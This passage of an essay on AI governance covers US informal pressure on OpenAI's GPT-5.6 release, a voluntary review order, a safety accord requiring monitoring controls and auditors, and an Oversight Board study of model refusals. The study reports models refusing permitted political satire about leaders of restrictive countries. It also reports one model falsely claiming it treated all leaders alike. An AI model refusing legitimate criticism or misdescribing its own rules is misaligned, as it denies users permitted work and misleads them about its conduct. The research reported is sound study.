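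In both exercises the company recruited the participants, designed the task and decided what to adopt, so the participants were only advisers. OpenAI did not show them its final proposals. A developer could give a panel more authority by promising in advance either to adopt any change that 70% of its members supported or to publish its reasons for refusing.

OpenAI has since written that it is still investing in collective alignment as a way to keep people in control of how AI behaves. To judge how much influence the public has, outsiders would need a list of later changes to the Model Spec that came from this work.

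### Public rules and informal pressure

A company can read a public rule, such as the EU ban on nudification tools, before it acts. Voters know whom to blame for the rule, and a court can strike it down. An official who phones a company and asks it to delay a product may get the same result without any of these checks.

The clearest example is the US government's request in late June 2026 that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

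OpenAI's own safety rules did not require the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre then evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, according to Quartz (2026). The government lifted the limits about two weeks after the launch. Yet a White House official told Axios for *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had not given OpenAI a "green light", because OpenAI did not need permission. By this account, the government never restricted anything, so a company or customer who disagreed had no decision to appeal.

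OpenAI also had little reason to fight, because it would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model and a lawsuit would probably have lasted longer than the delay. Customers outside the approved group lost the most, and they had no part in the talks.

American courts recognise informal pressure as a problem. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had pressed distributors to stop selling certain books without formally banning them. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), it confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. But a month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it held that social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts lacked standing to sue, because they had not shown that officials, rather than the companies' own judgement, had probably caused the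 removals.

GPT-5.6's customers would have better evidence of the cause, because OpenAI said publicly that this was not how it preferred to release the model. They would still have to show that the request amounted to a threat and that restricting access to a model suppresses speech.

Formal acts are easier to challenge. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, in a dispute that raised the question of who decides how the military may use AI. Anthropic could sue because the department had made a decision that a court could review. Critics can also object to a formal proposal before it is final. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft policy about AI companies that secretly train models to distort facts for ideological reasons, and Calvert (2026) criticised the draft's premise as speculative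 in *Chilling Political Dissent*.

Informal requests have some advantages. Officials can withdraw them quickly and tailor them to one model instead of writing a rule for the whole industry. GPT-5.6's restricted period was slightly shorter than Fable 5's suspension under formal export controls, and at least some customers could use GPT-5.6 throughout. If the government published each request within a few weeks, with the reasons that are safe to disclose, it would keep most of this flexibility and others could judge whether it had treated rival companies alike.

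### The June order and the September accord

The government made its request before it had finished the system meant to handle such cases. President Trump had signed the order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June. An earlier draft would have required 90 days of testing before release, according to The Next Web, but the final version made government review voluntary.

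The order directs agencies to create secret tests of how well models can hack, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can volunteer to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause stating that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The limit on GPT-5.6's customers therefore went further than the review the order described.

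Agencies finished the framework for these reviews by the order's deadline in early August. The White House declined to publish it, although only the tests and the threshold are classified. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed at the White House, reports that the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but that it doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models. During the 30 days, the developer has to limit its employees' access to the model.

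A developer can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins advised companies building models with significant hacking abilities that they should expect to need to ask the government. Participation is voluntary, but few companies would refuse a review if they expected officials to be less cooperative afterwards.

Twenty-eight organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump in September to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some parts may need to stay secret. The signatories argue that the government's early access could give it the power to deny a model to the public, and that sharing the rules with only the largest companies disadvantages smaller developers.

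The government has good reason to keep its tests secret, since developers could train on published questions and attackers could learn what it looks for. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing how long a review lasts or how a company can object to its result.

On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is public. The companies are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list as SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have:

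- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and after release;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor;
- an independent committee of its board that receives the reports.

The accord does not require government access to a model or a waiting period before a release. Its controls cover dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats, so it has little bearing on erotica or offensive jokes. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

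On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for the companies, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of its deadlines before anyone outside it has finished examining a model.

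This kind of moral commitment might still become a social norm if each company expects the others to keep it and to criticise those that don't. The first signs would be companies naming their auditors on time without further pressure, and publicly criticising any rival that doesn't.

### Models that refuse to criticise some leaders

Governments may also influence models without making any requests. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, investigated this in a July 2026 study. It compared five places that enforce laws against criticising those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) with five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

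In March the Board put seven requests to ten models from six companies. Two were for political criticism (a protest flyer or a satirical limerick), three were for a yes-or-no opinion on a government or leader, and two were for content about violence. The Board adapted each request to ten places and four targets in each place, such as the king or the government as a whole, and sent each version to each model five times. Of the resulting 14,000 attempts (10 × 7 × 10 × 4 × 5), 13,524 produced a response.

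On average, the models refused 14% of requests for flyers and limericks about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but individual models differed widely.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
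| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board also tested GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1. Two Google models are at opposite ends of the pattern, so neither a company's nationality nor its general policy can fully explain it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand or the Saudi crown prince. When it refused to criticise Turkey's president, it wrote that its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". A user who saw only that reply would have wrongly believed that the model treated all leaders alike. Gemini 3 Pro was more open about the difference, and sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the king.

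In *An Export We Don't Want*, an account of the study, Board member Suzor draws the "clear implication" that the models somehow reflect repressive countries' restrictions. The Board is more cautious in the report itself, saying that it cannot determine the cause. Companies may have trained the models to be careful, or the models may have absorbed the pattern from their training data. A *Nature* study from May supports the second possibility for other languages. According to ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), when the study's researchers asked ChatGPT in English whether China is a democracy, it answered that people generally don't consider China one, but in Chinese it said that this depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence the models.

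Concern for the user's safety could explain part of the result. The request for a flyer began by saying there was a protest in the country. The Board sent its requests from Australia, but the requests didn't mention that, so a model could reasonably assume that the user was about to hand out flyers in Riyadh. The models were also more likely to refuse flyers than limericks, and when they advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, they often mentioned the danger. They did not generally favour those governments. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, never recommended supporting one of them when it gave an opinion.

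Concern for the user's safety does not explain the results for Taiwan, where people can criticise the government freely. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. The model may have learned from material about Taiwan's dispute with China that Taiwan is a sensitive subject. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the study with a sentence added to the requests saying that the user lives in Brisbane and will hand out the flyers there. If the model still refused requests about Saudi Arabia as often, concern for the user's safety would be a poor explanation.

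### Whose rules a model sold worldwide should follow

If a company used a single global rule to obey every country's law, that rule would have to include every country's restrictions. Suppose it sells a model in 50 countries, each of which bans insults to its own head of state. Users everywhere would then be unable to use the model to mock any of the 50 leaders, although each law was meant to protect only one. An Australian would have to follow Thailand's rule without having a vote there, even though Thailand's government has no standing to set limits for Australians.

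The Oversight Board favours a different global rule, based on international human rights law, which gives political criticism especially strong protection. One advantage is that no company invented this law, but some governments have never accepted it in full. Saudi Arabia has not joined the main treaty on civil and political rights, and China signed but never ratified it. The low public support for offensive content in Mchangama's survey also makes a permissive rule on other kinds of speech harder to defend. A global rule is easier to justify for non-consensual sexual images of real people, which the major developers already prohibit everywhere.

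Separate rules for each country would allow for differences among democracies too. Germany, for example, bans Holocaust denial, while the United States allows it. Social networks already block some posts only where they are illegal, and in January xAI limited one of Grok's image restrictions to places where the images broke the law. But in Thailand, a developer taking this approach would help enforce a law that punishes people for criticising the king. Rules for each country are also hard to apply when other companies build a model into their own products, because the developer may not know where the final user is, and the developer has no control over a model released with open weights.

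Letting users choose avoids many of these arguments. OpenAI wrote after its survey that no single set of behaviours is likely to suit everyone, and suggested it might one day offer several defaults reflecting different values. A religious user could then turn off jokes about religion without stopping anyone else from asking for them. But most people probably never change a default, so whoever sets it keeps much of the power. User choice also can't protect people outside the conversation, and a company that offered Thai users the option to insult the king could be breaking Thai law.

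For a joke that offends only the person who requested it, user choice seems clearly best. For political criticism, a permissive global default is probably most defensible, with exceptions only in countries where the law would otherwise force the company to leave. The Board recommends that companies disclose what governments ask of them, and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer and which country it comes from. The Board's testers were in Australia, so they could have corrected Gemini 3 Pro if it had told them it was applying a Thai law to users in Thailand.
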